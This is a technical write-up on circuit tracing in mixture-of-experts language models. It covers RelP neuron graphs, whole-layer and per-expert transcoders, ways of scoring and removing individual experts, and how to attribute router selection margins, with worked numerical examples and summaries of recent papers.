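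A neuron also has to serve as a target, which requires more care than it does for a transcoder feature. The experts in Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 are gated networks (this "gate" is unrelated to the router). Each neuron takes two linear readings of the input, $p = w_p^{\top} x$ and $q = w_q^{\top} x$, and its activation is $a = \varphi(p)\,q$, where $\varphi$ is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. Because the activation is a product of two functions of the input, no single fixed reading vector describes it.

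RelP, short for relevance patching, changes the backward pass but not the forward pass. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three rules. RelP treats each nonlinearity as a constant multiplier set by its effect on the current input. It blocks gradients through the query and key paths that compute attention patterns. Where the model multiplies two activations element by element, RelP halves the gradient to each.

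For the common SiLU function, $\varphi(p) = p\,c$, where $c$ is the sigmoid of $p$. Freezing $c$ leaves the product $c\,p\,q$, and halving the gradients to $p$ and $q$ gives the reading vector

$$e = \tfrac{c}{2}\,\bigl(q\, w_p + p\, w_q\bigr), \qquad e^{\top} x = \tfrac{c}{2}\,(qp + pq) = a$$

The incoming contributions therefore add up to the neuron's activation. With $p = 2$ and $q = 3$, the activation is 5.28, and RelP assigns 2.64 to each reading. Multiplying each reading by its ordinary gradient would instead assign 6.54 to $p$ and 5.28 to $q$, which add up to more than twice the activation.

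The neuron-circuit method that Arora and colleagues use in *ADAG* comes from an earlier 2026 paper by Arora's group, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. It adds up the top output logits, propagates that sum backward under the RelP rules, and scores each neuron $m$ by its activation times the resulting gradient:

$$\alpha(m) = m \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{target}}{\partial m}$$

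This score covers all paths from the neuron to the output, whereas an edge covers only the direct path. In *ADAG*, the target is the sum of the top five logits, and the method keeps neurons whose score exceeds 0.5% of that sum.

The earlier paper found neuron circuits about as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Most of the evidence comes from dense models. One of the better tests is Shabalin and Piotrowski's graph for distress in Gemma 3 27B. They traced neurons downstream of a vector that induced distressed answers, then used a language model to narrow the candidates to 41. Multiplying those neurons' output weights by −4 lowered the share of conversations rated as clearly distressed from 66% to 31%, without measurably changing results on two general benchmarks. They don't report a comparison with an equal number of random neurons.

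Keeping only a layer's strongest neurons also approximates the layer badly. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the squared error of the top neurons, without correction, was larger than the variance of the layer's output. Adding one trained linear map brought the model's next-token predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, although the reconstruction error was still higher than the transcoders'. At 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs built on the Gemma Scope transcoders had better replacement scores than neuron graphs, but graphs built on top-k transcoders did not.

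RelP may also have weaknesses. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues used learned masks to beat baselines including AttnLRP, a relevance-propagation method like RelP.

Mixture-of-experts models may suit attribution graphs built from neurons better than dense models. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers of several models for single units that detect one of 1,500 common two-word phrases. They checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most strongly activated the chosen unit. The match rate was 20.1% for routed neurons in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, 0.0% for neurons in the dense Gemma 3 4B, and 75.6% for a transcoder on that dense model. However, a layer of Gemma 4 has about nine times as many neurons to choose from as a layer of the dense model. A routed neuron is also inactive whenever the router skips its expert, so the router probably accounts for some of the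 apparent precision.

### How RelP could treat the router

Extending RelP to an expert layer requires a rule for the product $g_i E_i(x)$, and the three rules in *ADAG* do not determine one. The simplest rule is to stop the gradient at the gate weight, as RelP does with attention's query and key paths. This gives the fixed-gate graph, in which the neuron in the example keeps its full edge of 0.538.

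Another option is the halving rule, since the layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. The rule assigns half of the edge to the neuron and half to the router. This preserves the total, but every routed neuron loses half its credit while neurons in an ungated shared expert lose none.

The router's half is awkward to pass further back. Treating the softmax as a constant multiplier means writing $g_i$ as $(g_i/s_i)\,s_i$, but adding the same number to every router score changes the ratio $g_i/s_i$ even though the gate weights stay the same. In the example, lowering all the scores by 1 makes expert 2's score zero, so its ratio is undefined. Stopping the gradient avoids this problem but leaves what drove the router to a separate analysis. A third option is to let automatic differentiation handle the gate weights as usual, which adds the weight term and so gives up the fixed-gate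 decomposition.

### One transcoder for the whole layer

A transcoder can also replace the entire expert layer, including the router, as it would a dense layer. Existing software can use the result without modification.

The routing is then implicit in the encoder. The features were trained to reproduce the output of whichever experts the router selected, so they had to learn to predict the selection as well as the experts' computations. An edge into such a feature may reflect influence that passed through the router in the original model, through an expert's neurons, or through both. The graph has no expert labels or gate weights to separate these paths. A researcher could log which experts ran when a feature was active, but this would only show a correlation, and one feature may cover several experts.

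The error term also combines different kinds of failure. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on two tokens, with gate weights of 0.269 and 0.5. The layer adds the neuron's output direction 1.08 times on one token and 2.00 times on the other. A transcoder feature that reproduces only the neuron's activation has the same value on both tokens, so the best it can do is add the direction 1.54 times, which is off by 0.46 on each. To reduce this error, the feature has to estimate the gate weight from the input.

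An expert layer is harder for a transcoder to approximate near selection boundaries, because the layer's output can jump when the router swaps one expert for another. In the three-expert example, the logit falls by 0.807 when expert 3 replaces expert 2. A transcoder that gives nearly the same prediction on both sides of that boundary must be wrong by at least 0.40 on one of them, and the graph assigns this error to the error node. A transcoder with thresholds can also jump, but to match the layer its jumps would have to occur at the router's boundaries.

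Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a whole-layer transcoder on layer 26 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. That layer has 256 routed experts of 512 neurons each and a shared expert of the same size, for a total of 131,584 neurons. A typical transcoder for a model of this size would have 262,144 features, or about two per neuron. Since a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, a perfect transcoder could have one feature for each sign of each neuron, which would reveal nothing new.

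One experiment compared two top-k transcoders, each with 32 active features per token. One started from random weights, and the other started with its encoder set to the neurons' own input directions. The experiment counted the "neuron features" in each, defined as features whose encoder and decoder both match a single neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

| Starting weights | Features that match a neuron | Neurons that have a matching feature |
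|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.8% | 25.6% |
| Neuron directions | 30.7% | 44.0% |

Even with the favorable start, more than half of the neurons had no counterpart. The randomly initialized transcoder tended to match neurons whose features would fire often. In dense Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, a transcoder with about 256,000 features matched 93% of one layer's neurons, but that layer had only 10,240 neurons and the test compared only decoders.

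The authors conclude that transcoders have no meaningful advantage unless they have far more features than the layer has neurons. They recommend at least four times as many, which in their view rules out transcoders for expert models in practice. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because they tested one layer of one model and did not build a graph from it. A feature that matches no neuron could also still be useful. But the result weakens the case for the easiest option. Even a feature that copies a known expert's neuron doesn't reliably show that the expert ran, because the feature can fire on a token that the router sent to other experts.

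### A separate substitute for each expert

A middle course is to train a small transcoder $\hat{E}_i$ for each expert and keep the original router. The layer's output then splits as

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, \hat{E}_i(x) + \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, \bigl(E_i(x) - \hat{E}_i(x)\bigr)$$

The edge formula for neurons also applies to features inside $\hat{E}_i$, with the feature's activation and decoder vector in place of the neuron's. The route stays visible, and each selected expert can have its own error node, so if a graph explains a token poorly, the researcher can see which expert's substitute causes the problem. Selection errors don't arise on the original prompt, because the real router made the selection.

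Training a separate transcoder for each expert requires more data. Qwen3.5 routes each token to 8 of 256 experts, so an average expert processes one token in 32. Some of Shabalin and Piotrowski's dense transcoders were trained on 400 million tokens. An average expert would receive 12.5 million of those, and a rarely used one far fewer. At four features per neuron, the routed experts in a single layer would need 524,288 features in 256 separate dictionaries, though only 16,384 would have to be computed for each token.

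An intervention can also activate an expert that was not used in the original run. The expert's substitute is available, but the recorded run contains no error term for it. If the nodes are neurons, the researcher can run the new expert and read its activations.

| Nodes | What becomes of the route | What the error term contains |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the selected experts | Visible: every node has an expert and a recorded gate weight | Known neurons that the cutoff removed |
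| One transcoder for the layer | Hidden in the encoder | Errors in the experts' outputs, mixed with errors in predicting selection and gate weights |
| One substitute per expert | Visible: the original router supplies the set and weights | Each selected expert's approximation error, times its gate weight |

For now, neurons look like the safest starting point for studying experts with an attribution graph. The per-expert version might give more readable nodes, but it needs a lot of training before anyone can check whether it does.

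### Graphs from real expert models

Shabalin and Piotrowski built RelP neuron graphs for Gemma 4 26B-A4B on 23 short prompts covering code, non-English text, factual recall, sequence continuation and arithmetic. They added up the influence of the nodes in each expert to see how evenly influence was spread across experts.

They used the Gini index, which is 0 when every expert has the same influence and close to 1 when a single expert has all of it. The index averaged 0.92 within a layer. When they divided each node's influence evenly among the eight experts active on its token, it fell to 0.62. That baseline is above zero because different tokens use different experts and some tokens matter more than others. If the index covers all 128 routed experts, it would be 0.92 if about 10 experts shared all the influence equally, and 0.62 if about 49 did.

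Layers with only a few surviving nodes will look concentrated whatever the model does. Repeating the calculation only for layers with at least 20 routed nodes in every graph gave 0.88 against 0.55, so sparse layers do not explain the whole gap.

The even-spread baseline still favors the concentration hypothesis too much, because a neuron belongs to one expert and can't be divided among eight. Randomly assigning 20 equally influential nodes to eight experts gives an average Gini index of about 0.31 among those eight, whereas spreading them evenly gives 0. A random-assignment baseline would probably be above 0.55, which would narrow the gap. It seems unlikely to close the gap, since the two most influential routed experts held over half of the routed influence, but no one has reported that comparison.

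In a handful of manually inspected graphs of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, which selects 10 of 512 experts, a single routed expert dominated in many layers, and its neurons activated on similar themes. If this holds up, a graph could perhaps treat a few neurons from one expert as a natural unit.

The routed experts as a group had less influence. In most layers of Gemma 4, the shared expert held more than half of the influence, and in the last five layers (25 to 29), pruning removed every routed node. Shabalin and Piotrowski call their observations preliminary and suggest that the formulation of attribution graphs may be at fault, or that the routed experts may matter less in some layers.

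The edge formula suggests how the formulation could produce such a result. If gate weights sum to one and all active neurons have similar activations and alignments, each of the 5,632 routed neurons counts for an eighth as much as a neuron in the shared expert. Together they are equivalent to 704 shared-expert neurons. The shared expert has 2,112 neurons, so it would have 75% of the influence, or 86% if the backward pass also halved the gradient at the gate weight. These figures are only a reference point, because training can offset the difference by giving routed experts larger output weights, and Gemma 4 may scale its gate weights differently. Still, they show that the shared expert can have more than half the influence without any special explanation.

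The paper doesn't say which backward rule it used for gate weights, so the shared expert's lead could be partly an artifact of halving. Reporting the same 23 graphs with the gradient stopped at the gate weights would show how much of the lead comes from halving.

Any pruning cutoff applied to neurons individually also tends to bias the graph against routed experts. For example, when the top logits sum to 100, the *ADAG* cutoff is 0.5. A neuron with an activation of 4 and an alignment of 0.5 contributes 2.0 directly in a shared expert, so it stays in the graph. In a routed expert with a gate weight of 1/8, the same neuron contributes 0.25 and is pruned. Eight such routed neurons together contribute as much as the shared one, but the graph loses all of them.

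Routing may still matter in the final layers even though the pruned graph has no routed nodes there. Yoon and colleagues found that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the last layer's choice of experts could matter a great deal on uncertain tokens, though the comparison is loose because that model has no shared expert. Scoring whole experts before pruning is one way to detect when a graph would lose every routed node from a layer where the choice of experts affects the answer.

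### Support in public tools

Public software for expert models takes the whole-layer approach. The package page for version 0.5.0 of circuit-tracer, the library by Hanna and colleagues, lists ready-made transcoders for several model families. This version comes from a fork of the original repository. The only expert model listed is GPT-OSS-20B, which uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters per token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* page. The package page lists one cross-layer transcoder for this model and no per-expert transcoders.

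A cross-layer transcoder departs further from the model's routing than a per-layer one, because a feature that reads at layer 5 may supply part of the output of layer 12's experts before layer 12's router has received its input. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) argues that, in general, the sparsity penalty rewards cross-layer transcoders for skipping intermediate steps, so features in the middle layers go missing. In an expert model, those steps could include the ones that determine which experts a later layer selects.

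The circuit-tracer page does not describe any nodes for experts or gate weights. The library lets users set features to chosen values and see how the output changes, but the page does not state whether the routers in GPT-OSS-20B recompute their expert selection during these interventions.

A 2026 Neuronpedia newsletter announced an OpenMOSS tool that traces how attention patterns arise and, separately, support for top-k transcoders in circuit-tracer. The "top-k" here refers to the number of features that stay active, not to expert routing. Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* page lists sparse autoencoders for the residual stream rather than transcoders. Draye and colleagues demonstrate their library only on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, both dense, and pass its transcoders to circuit-tracer to compute the graphs. A researcher would have to extend these tools to label neuron nodes by expert and put recorded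 gate weights on their edges.

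## Scoring the contribution of a whole expert

Scoring whole experts can reveal contributions that pruning removes from a neuron graph. It also takes much less compute, since a token passes through only a few experts per layer but thousands of neurons. However, researchers use several scores, and the choice of score can change which expert ranks as most important and even whether an expert appears to have helped or hurt.

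### Scores computed from the original run

Using the gate weight $g_i$ as a score takes no extra computation because the model already produces it, but it doesn't account for the expert's output. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out that a selected expert might output a vector close to zero. To find the texts on which an expert is most active, they multiply its gate weight by the length of its output vector, $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$. This product measures how far the expert moved the residual stream, regardless of direction.

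A researcher who wants to know whether the expert favored a particular next word needs its direct contribution to that word's logit:

$$D_i = g_i\, E_i(x)^{\top} J\, w_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the unembedding vector for word $t$, and $J$ is the final normalization with its denominator frozen. The score is the sum of the direct edges from all the expert's neurons to the logit, so positive and negative contributions from different neurons cancel. It leaves out the expert's effect through later layers, which may be most of the effect of an expert in an early layer.

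Gate weights are poor predictors of the effect of removing an expert. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested five layers each of OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At 200 token positions per layer, they zeroed the selected expert with the highest gate weight and recorded the change in next-token loss, then did the same for the selected expert with the lowest. Removing the top-weighted expert reliably increased the loss more in only one of the 15 layers, the last layer of OLMoE, where the average difference was still small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Statistics computed over a whole corpus, such as how often the router selects an expert, did not reliably predict the effect of removal in any layer.

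Redundancy is part of the reason. In the layers tested among OLMoE's first ten, zeroing the seven highest-weighted of the eight selected experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, which corresponds to lowering the correct token's probability by about 8%. In the last layer, zeroing just two experts raised it by 0.155. The test may also understate what gate weights can predict. Removing an expert can raise or lower the loss, so a high gate weight could predict a large change but not its direction, and averaging signed changes would hide this.

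Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, scored experts by their contributions to features instead of words. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output $y$ of an expert layer. Before the autoencoder decides which features to keep, the value of feature $m$ is a linear reading of $y$ plus a bias, so it splits exactly across the selected experts:

$$w_m^{\top} y + b_m = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, w_m^{\top} E_i(x) + b_m$$

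Suppose expert 1 has a gate weight of 0.731 and its output has a reading of 0.5, while expert 2 has a gate weight of 0.269 and a reading of 4. Their contributions are 0.37 and 1.08, so expert 2 supplies 75% of the feature despite having 27% of the gate weight. Zhuo and colleagues discard negative contributions and scale the positive ones to sum to one.

In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the eight gate weights averaged 0.231, whereas the largest contribution share averaged 0.512. The smallest gate weight averaged 0.074, and the smallest share 0.005. Some of this gap would appear even if experts had no preferences among features, because the largest of several varying shares is well above their average. If a stick is broken at random into eight pieces, the longest piece averages 0.34 of its length. Counting a feature only when it is active also favors cases where some expert contributed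 strongly.

The corpus-wide figures are more convincing, because random variation between tokens would mostly average out. Zhuo and colleagues averaged the shares over 1.5 billion tokens and called an expert dominant for a feature if it supplied at least 20% of the total. In layer 30, 62% of the roughly one million features had exactly one dominant expert and another 23% had two. They didn't remove any experts, so their results don't show whether removing one mainly affects the features it dominates.

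### Three meanings of removal

Removing an expert leaves a gap in the mixture. A researcher can leave it empty by zeroing the expert's output, rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, or let the router select the next-best expert. With $f$ again the layer's contribution to a logit and $c_i$ that of expert $i$ at a gate weight of one, and with original weights that sum to one, the changes in the logit are

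$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = -g_i c_i, \qquad \Delta_{\text{rescale}} = \frac{g_i}{1 - g_i}\,(f - c_i), \qquad \Delta_{\text{replace}} = \sum_{j \in S'} g_j' c_j - f$$

where $S'$ is the set that the router selects without expert $i$, and $g_j'$ are the new gate weights. In the three-expert example, the scores come out as follows.

| Score | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate weight | 0.731 | 0.269 |
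| Direct contribution | +2.193 | +0.269 |
| Change when zeroed | −2.193 | −0.269 |
| Change when the remaining weight is rescaled | −1.462 | +0.538 |
| Change when expert 3 takes its place | −2.887 | −0.711 |

Zeroing an expert measures how much the output depended on the vector the expert wrote. It matches the fixed-gate treatment, and here the resulting change in the output equals the direct contribution with its sign reversed. The two can differ in a full model, because zeroing an expert also changes the input to later layers.

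Rescaling compares the expert with the rest of the mixture. Expert 2 raises the logit by 1 per unit of weight, but the layer averages 2.462, so giving expert 2's weight to expert 1 raises the logit. An expert can therefore contribute positively to a word's logit even when the logit would be higher if the other selected experts had its weight.

Replacement shows what would happen if the expert were unavailable, as it would be after pruning. The result depends as much on the next-best expert as on the one removed. If expert 3 contributed 1 instead of −2, removing expert 2 would change the logit by only +0.04. A replacement can also alter which experts run in later layers, an effect that *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* estimates separately.

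The choice can have large effects in real models. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, disabled the less active half of the experts in every layer and compared these procedures with the same experts disabled each time. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better.

| Model | Intact | Zeroed | Rescaled | Replaced |
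|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10.89 | 798.58 | 16,072.70 | 232.77 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.00 | 17.21 | 258,621.64 | 45.20 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | 7.89 | 112.63 | 73.98 | 44.26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.01 | 11.23 | 11.54 | 10.90 |

OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite don't normally rescale their gate weights, so the selected weights sum to less than one. Suppose they sum to 0.40 and a researcher removes an expert with a weight of 0.05. Rescaling the remaining 0.35 to one multiplies each remaining expert's output by 2.86, so most of the measured effect could come from this amplification. Granite and Qwen3 already rescale their weights to one, so rescaling after a removal only makes up for the removed expert's share.

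Rescaling may be harmful even in those models. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to skip experts and found that accuracy was lower with rescaling than without it.

Disabling half of all experts is far more drastic than removing one from one prompt, so the perplexities don't indicate how much a single removal matters. They do show that neither zeroing nor replacement is consistently less damaging, since zeroing did less damage in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and replacement did less in OLMoE.

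### Direct attribution on matched prompts

Herbst and colleagues used direct contributions to test whether descriptions of experts predict what the experts do. They had a language model write a one-sentence label for each expert, based on 20 texts where the expert's weighted output was largest and on the words it promoted there. They picked 10 random experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE-1B-7B. For each of these experts, a language model used the label to write 20 new test cases, which the researchers checked by hand. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word that it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

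In most of the matched cases, the expert ranked first, or at least in the top eight, among the layer's 64 experts by contribution to the target. On control prompts written for other experts in the same layer, the router selected the expert in 20% of cases.

These results are weaker than they look. OLMoE selects eight experts per token, and the other 56 contribute exactly zero. Any selected expert with a positive contribution is therefore in the top eight, so only a first-place rank distinguishes a leading expert from the other contributors. The control figure is also close to chance, since a router that used all experts equally would leave out a given expert for 87.5% of tokens.

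The experiment does support the claim that the labels predict routing. The router consistently selected the experts on their matched prompts, compared with a chance rate of 12.5%. The test only divides up the output of an ordinary run, though Herbst and colleagues describe it as causal. An expert could rank first and still be dispensable, because other experts or later layers might compensate if it were removed.

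### Restoring a clean expert output

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, by Lu and colleagues, intervenes on the model using prompts from CounterFact, a set of factual statements such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", each with a true completion ("Virginia") and a false one ("Milan"). The score is the true word's logit minus the false word's. Adding random noise to the subject's token embeddings impairs recall and lowers the score. The experiment then restores parts of the clean run at the prompt's last token and measures how much the score recovers.

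To restore a single expert, the researchers add the difference between its weighted outputs in the two runs to the layer's output in the noised run:

$$\delta_i = g_i^{\text{clean}} E_i(x^{\text{clean}}) - g_i^{\text{noised}} E_i(x^{\text{noised}})$$

An expert's gate weight is zero in any run where the router didn't select it, so the score mixes changes in the expert's own output with changes in routing. For example, if an expert contributes 2 per unit of gate weight in both runs, but its gate weight is 0.3 in one and 0.1 in the other, the difference of 0.4 in its contribution comes entirely from the router.

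For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Lu and colleagues used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, then tested them on another 128. Restoring the whole output of layer 44 raised the score by 0.901. Restoring only expert 69 in that layer raised it by 0.463, or 51% as much. That increase was 0.400 larger than the one from restoring other experts selected on the same prompts. A patch taken from a different fact lowered the score by 0.032, so the effect depends on the particular fact.

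However, the noise had lowered the score by about 5.7 on average. The whole layer restored about 16% of that loss and expert 69 restored about 8%, and the true word never became the model's top prediction. Expert 69 was the best of the selected experts in 53 of 115 cases, which is well above chance but less than half.

Expert 69's patches also tended to be larger than those of other experts. Its advantage over the selected expert with the closest gate weight was 0.459, which fell to 0.188 after Lu and colleagues scaled both patches to the same length. They conclude that patch size does not explain the advantage, but size probably explains a good part of it, since more than half disappeared after scaling. The remainder is still clearly positive.

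The same procedure did not find a single important expert in Mixtral-8x7B, which selects two of eight experts. Restoring layer 19 raised the score by 0.457, but restoring the chosen expert raised it by only 0.099, less than restoring the other selected expert did. Restoring both raised it by 0.461. This was on average 0.303 more than restoring a random pair, but most random pairs include an expert that was active in neither run and so restores nothing. In the 70 cases where noise had changed the selected pair, restoring the pair from the clean run beat restoring other pairs of experts active in at least one run by only 0.176.

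Restoring every expert selected in either Mixtral run should give the same result as restoring the whole layer, because the layer's output is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs. The measured values were 0.490 and 0.457, so differences of a few hundredths in these experiments may be numerical error.

### Knocking out single experts

The most striking single-expert effects come from very small models. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models of 76 to 84 million parameters on Wikipedia text, with eight layers of 1,024 experts each. For a given prompt, they zeroed the weights of the top-weighted expert in one layer at a time and measured the change in the next-word distribution with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

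The largest divergence, 0.468, came from zeroing an expert in layer 6 on the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". This lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. Averaged over prompts, the divergence was 0.232 in layer 0 and 0.162 in layer 6, the two most sensitive layers.

In this model, each expert reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction, so it amounts to a single neuron. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons. Ternovtsii and Bilak state that they don't claim the results carry over to larger experts or production models.

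They also tried removal with replacement, blocking the router from choosing an expert so that another could take its place. Blocking an expert associated with place names lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%, and blocking one associated with time lowered the probability of temporal words by 34%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because the router selects at most 12 of the 1,024 experts per layer, so a random expert has about a 1% chance of running on a given token.

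*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) uses a stricter control. It compared the effect of removing one naturally selected expert associated with a concept, such as religion or clock times, with that of removing a matched expert not associated with the concept. On 64 prompts per concept, removing the associated expert did not reliably lower the probability of the concept's words more than removing the matched expert did. For clock times, that probability was already 99.98%, so the prompts may have been too easy to reveal partial damage. The model may also compensate for a single missing expert, as the redundancy in OLMoE's earlier layers suggests.

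### Whether an expert is a natural unit

The layer's output is a weighted sum over experts, so an expert is always a valid unit for dividing up a contribution, as is a neuron or any group of neurons. A high score for an expert also explains something if the expert has a single function, but researchers disagree about whether experts do.

Herbst and colleagues argue that it does. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, such as LaTeX fractions or adverbs, from a few neurons at a time. In 12 models, single neurons in experts detected the concepts better than those in dense layers, and OLMoE-1B-7B even outperformed the dense OLMo-7B. The comparison somewhat favors the experts because OLMoE has about a million expert neurons to search, three times as many as OLMo-7B has, and because the probes for each expert used only tokens the router had already sent to it.

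They also labeled hundreds of experts automatically. They tested each label by having a second language model use it to tell texts on which the expert was highly active from texts belonging to other experts. Most labels scored above 0.8 out of 1. On this basis, they describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

But both the labels and the test used only an expert's 40 most active texts, taken from 2 million tokens. An OLMoE expert would process about 250,000 of those tokens if the router used all experts equally. A label could therefore describe one function accurately and miss another that produces smaller outputs. Labels can also be too narrow for the most active texts. The label for one expert in OLMoE's last layer described verbs of achievement, but the expert also promoted ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", so the label matched only 10% of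 the expert's test examples.

A single expert may well serve several functions. *RouterInterp* (2026) proposes that each expert serves a collection of small, unrelated "micro-domains". This fits an example from Zhuo and colleagues, in which the features dominated by expert 72 in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B cover both exercise and health, and algorithms and data structures. Other experts, such as expert 50, look much more coherent. A language model judged 87% of the sampled features for expert 50 to be about Java development, compared with 2% of features from the other experts. A high score for expert 50 therefore suggests that the contribution was about Java development, whereas a high score for expert 72 leaves at least two possible topics.

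*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, by Zhou and colleagues, argues that specialization is better described at the level of neurons. In six models, they scored every routed neuron by multiplying its activation, its gate weight and the length of its output direction, and combined the results over the texts of a domain such as medicine or code. They kept the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Separate samples of the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, and different domains shared 15–24%, while about 6% would be expected for random sets.

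The neurons cluster in certain experts. In each model, experts with an unusually high share of a domain's neurons made up 13–23% of all experts on average, but held 66–83% of the neurons selected for that domain alone. The same experts also contained neurons selected for other domains. The neurons selected in two samples of a domain overlapped by 22–40 percentage points more than they would have if the same number had been drawn at random from each expert. A whole-expert score therefore loses information about which part of the expert was active.

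This is compatible with task experts, because a domain such as medicine involves many tasks, and its neurons would be spread over many experts even if each expert had only one task. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) adds that the geometry a router uses need not match human categories unless training enforces it. So an expert could have a consistent role that is hard to describe. For circuit tracing, it seems sensible to score whole experts first and then examine the individual neurons in the high-scoring ones.

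### Reading a high score

A high direct contribution means that the expert's output raised a particular logit on a particular prompt, given the experts that ran and their gate weights. To claim that the model needed the expert, a researcher has to remove it and state what replaced it. Neither measurement shows that the expert stores a fact. Restoring expert 69 in Qwen3 helped recall, but a fact could depend on many other components, and the patch covered only the last token of the prompt.

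A low score is also ambiguous. If two experts could each supply the same information, zeroing either one might change little, while zeroing both would change a lot.

Percentage scores depend on whether the total includes the shared experts, which many analyses leave out. *MoE Lens* (2026) focuses on routed experts on the grounds that shared ones hold common knowledge, and Engmann and colleagues never modified the shared experts in Qwen1.5-MoE or DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Suppose a layer adds 5 to a logit, 4 from a shared expert and 1 from the routed experts combined. A routed expert that adds 0.8 then accounts for 80% of the routed contribution but 16% of the layer's. This isn't rare, since the shared expert had more than half of the influence in most layers of the Gemma 4 graphs.

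*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) scores both shared and routed experts. It concludes that shared experts handle basic steps, such as identifying "Canada" as a country, while routed experts refine the result, for instance by linking Canada to Ottawa. If so, ranking only the routed experts would miss the experts that identified Canada as a country.

If the layer adds a shared expert's output without a gate weight, the same formula gives the expert's direct contribution, with the gate weight set to one. Removing the shared expert is then unambiguous within the layer, because no weights need rescaling and no other expert replaces it. A ranking by gate weight cannot include the shared expert, because the router never scores it.

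## Explaining why the router chose those experts

A graph with a fixed gate shows what the selected experts did, but not why the router selected them. Researchers can trace the selection with much the same tools, because the router computes its scores from the residual stream, just as a feature computes its activation. The most useful target for this attribution is usually the selection margin.

### Splitting a margin into contributions

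The residual stream vector $z$ is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote: the token embedding, the outputs of attention heads, and the outputs of earlier experts times their gate weights. Before the router reads it, the model typically divides it by its root mean square $r$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale $\gamma$. If the researcher freezes $r$ at its original value, every router score is linear in $z$. For the lowest-scoring selected expert $i$ and the highest-scoring unselected expert $j$, the margin is then

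$$m = s_i - s_j = \sum_c \frac{(w_i - w_j)^{\top}(\gamma \odot z_c)}{r} + (\beta_i - \beta_j)$$

Here $z_c$ is the vector that component $c$ wrote, $w_i$ is expert $i$'s row of router weights, $\beta_i$ is its router bias (zero in many models), and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

In the three-expert layer, experts 2 and 3 had scores of 1.0 and 0.9. Suppose the researcher splits both scores among an attention head, an earlier expert, the token embedding and an error term for whatever the chosen nodes leave out.

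| Source | Expert 2's score | Expert 3's score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | +0.60 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Earlier expert | +0.70 | +0.85 | −0.15 |
| Token embedding | −0.10 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Error | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Without the head's contribution, the margin would be −0.25, so expert 3 would replace expert 2. Removing the embedding's contribution would not change the selection, because the margin would still be positive, at 0.05.

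Expert 2's score alone would give the wrong explanation for its selection. The earlier expert contributes the most to that score, 0.70, but it raises expert 3's score even more, which reduces expert 2's margin over expert 3. The token embedding increases the margin, even though it lowers expert 2's score, because it lowers expert 3's score further. To explain the selection of an expert well above the cutoff, the researcher can substitute that expert for $i$. For example, expert 1 has a margin of 1.1 over expert 3.

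The error term in this example is larger than the margin. If the error were −0.30 instead of −0.15, the router would have selected expert 3, so the named components don't fully explain the choice. This problem is more likely in close selections, where even a small error can exceed the margin.

*RouterInterp* offers some evidence that such errors matter. It ranks sparse autoencoder features by a gradient-based estimate of how removing each one would affect an expert's selection. A language model then describes the expert from texts that contain the expert's top 45 features, including texts where the router did not select it. In gpt-oss-20b, routing predictions based on the features were weakest in layer 16, where the autoencoder also reconstructed activations worst, leaving 19–23% of their variance unexplained.

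The selected features carry useful information. When a second language model used the descriptions to predict routing in gpt-oss-20b, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.49. Descriptions written from the expert's activating texts without features scored 0.42, and always predicting selection would score 0.26. However, both kinds of description summarize an expert's behavior over many texts, whereas a margin split explains one selection on one prompt.

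### When the split predicts a switch

The contributions add up exactly on the original prompt, but they may not exactly predict the effect of a removal, because the removal may change the frozen quantities.

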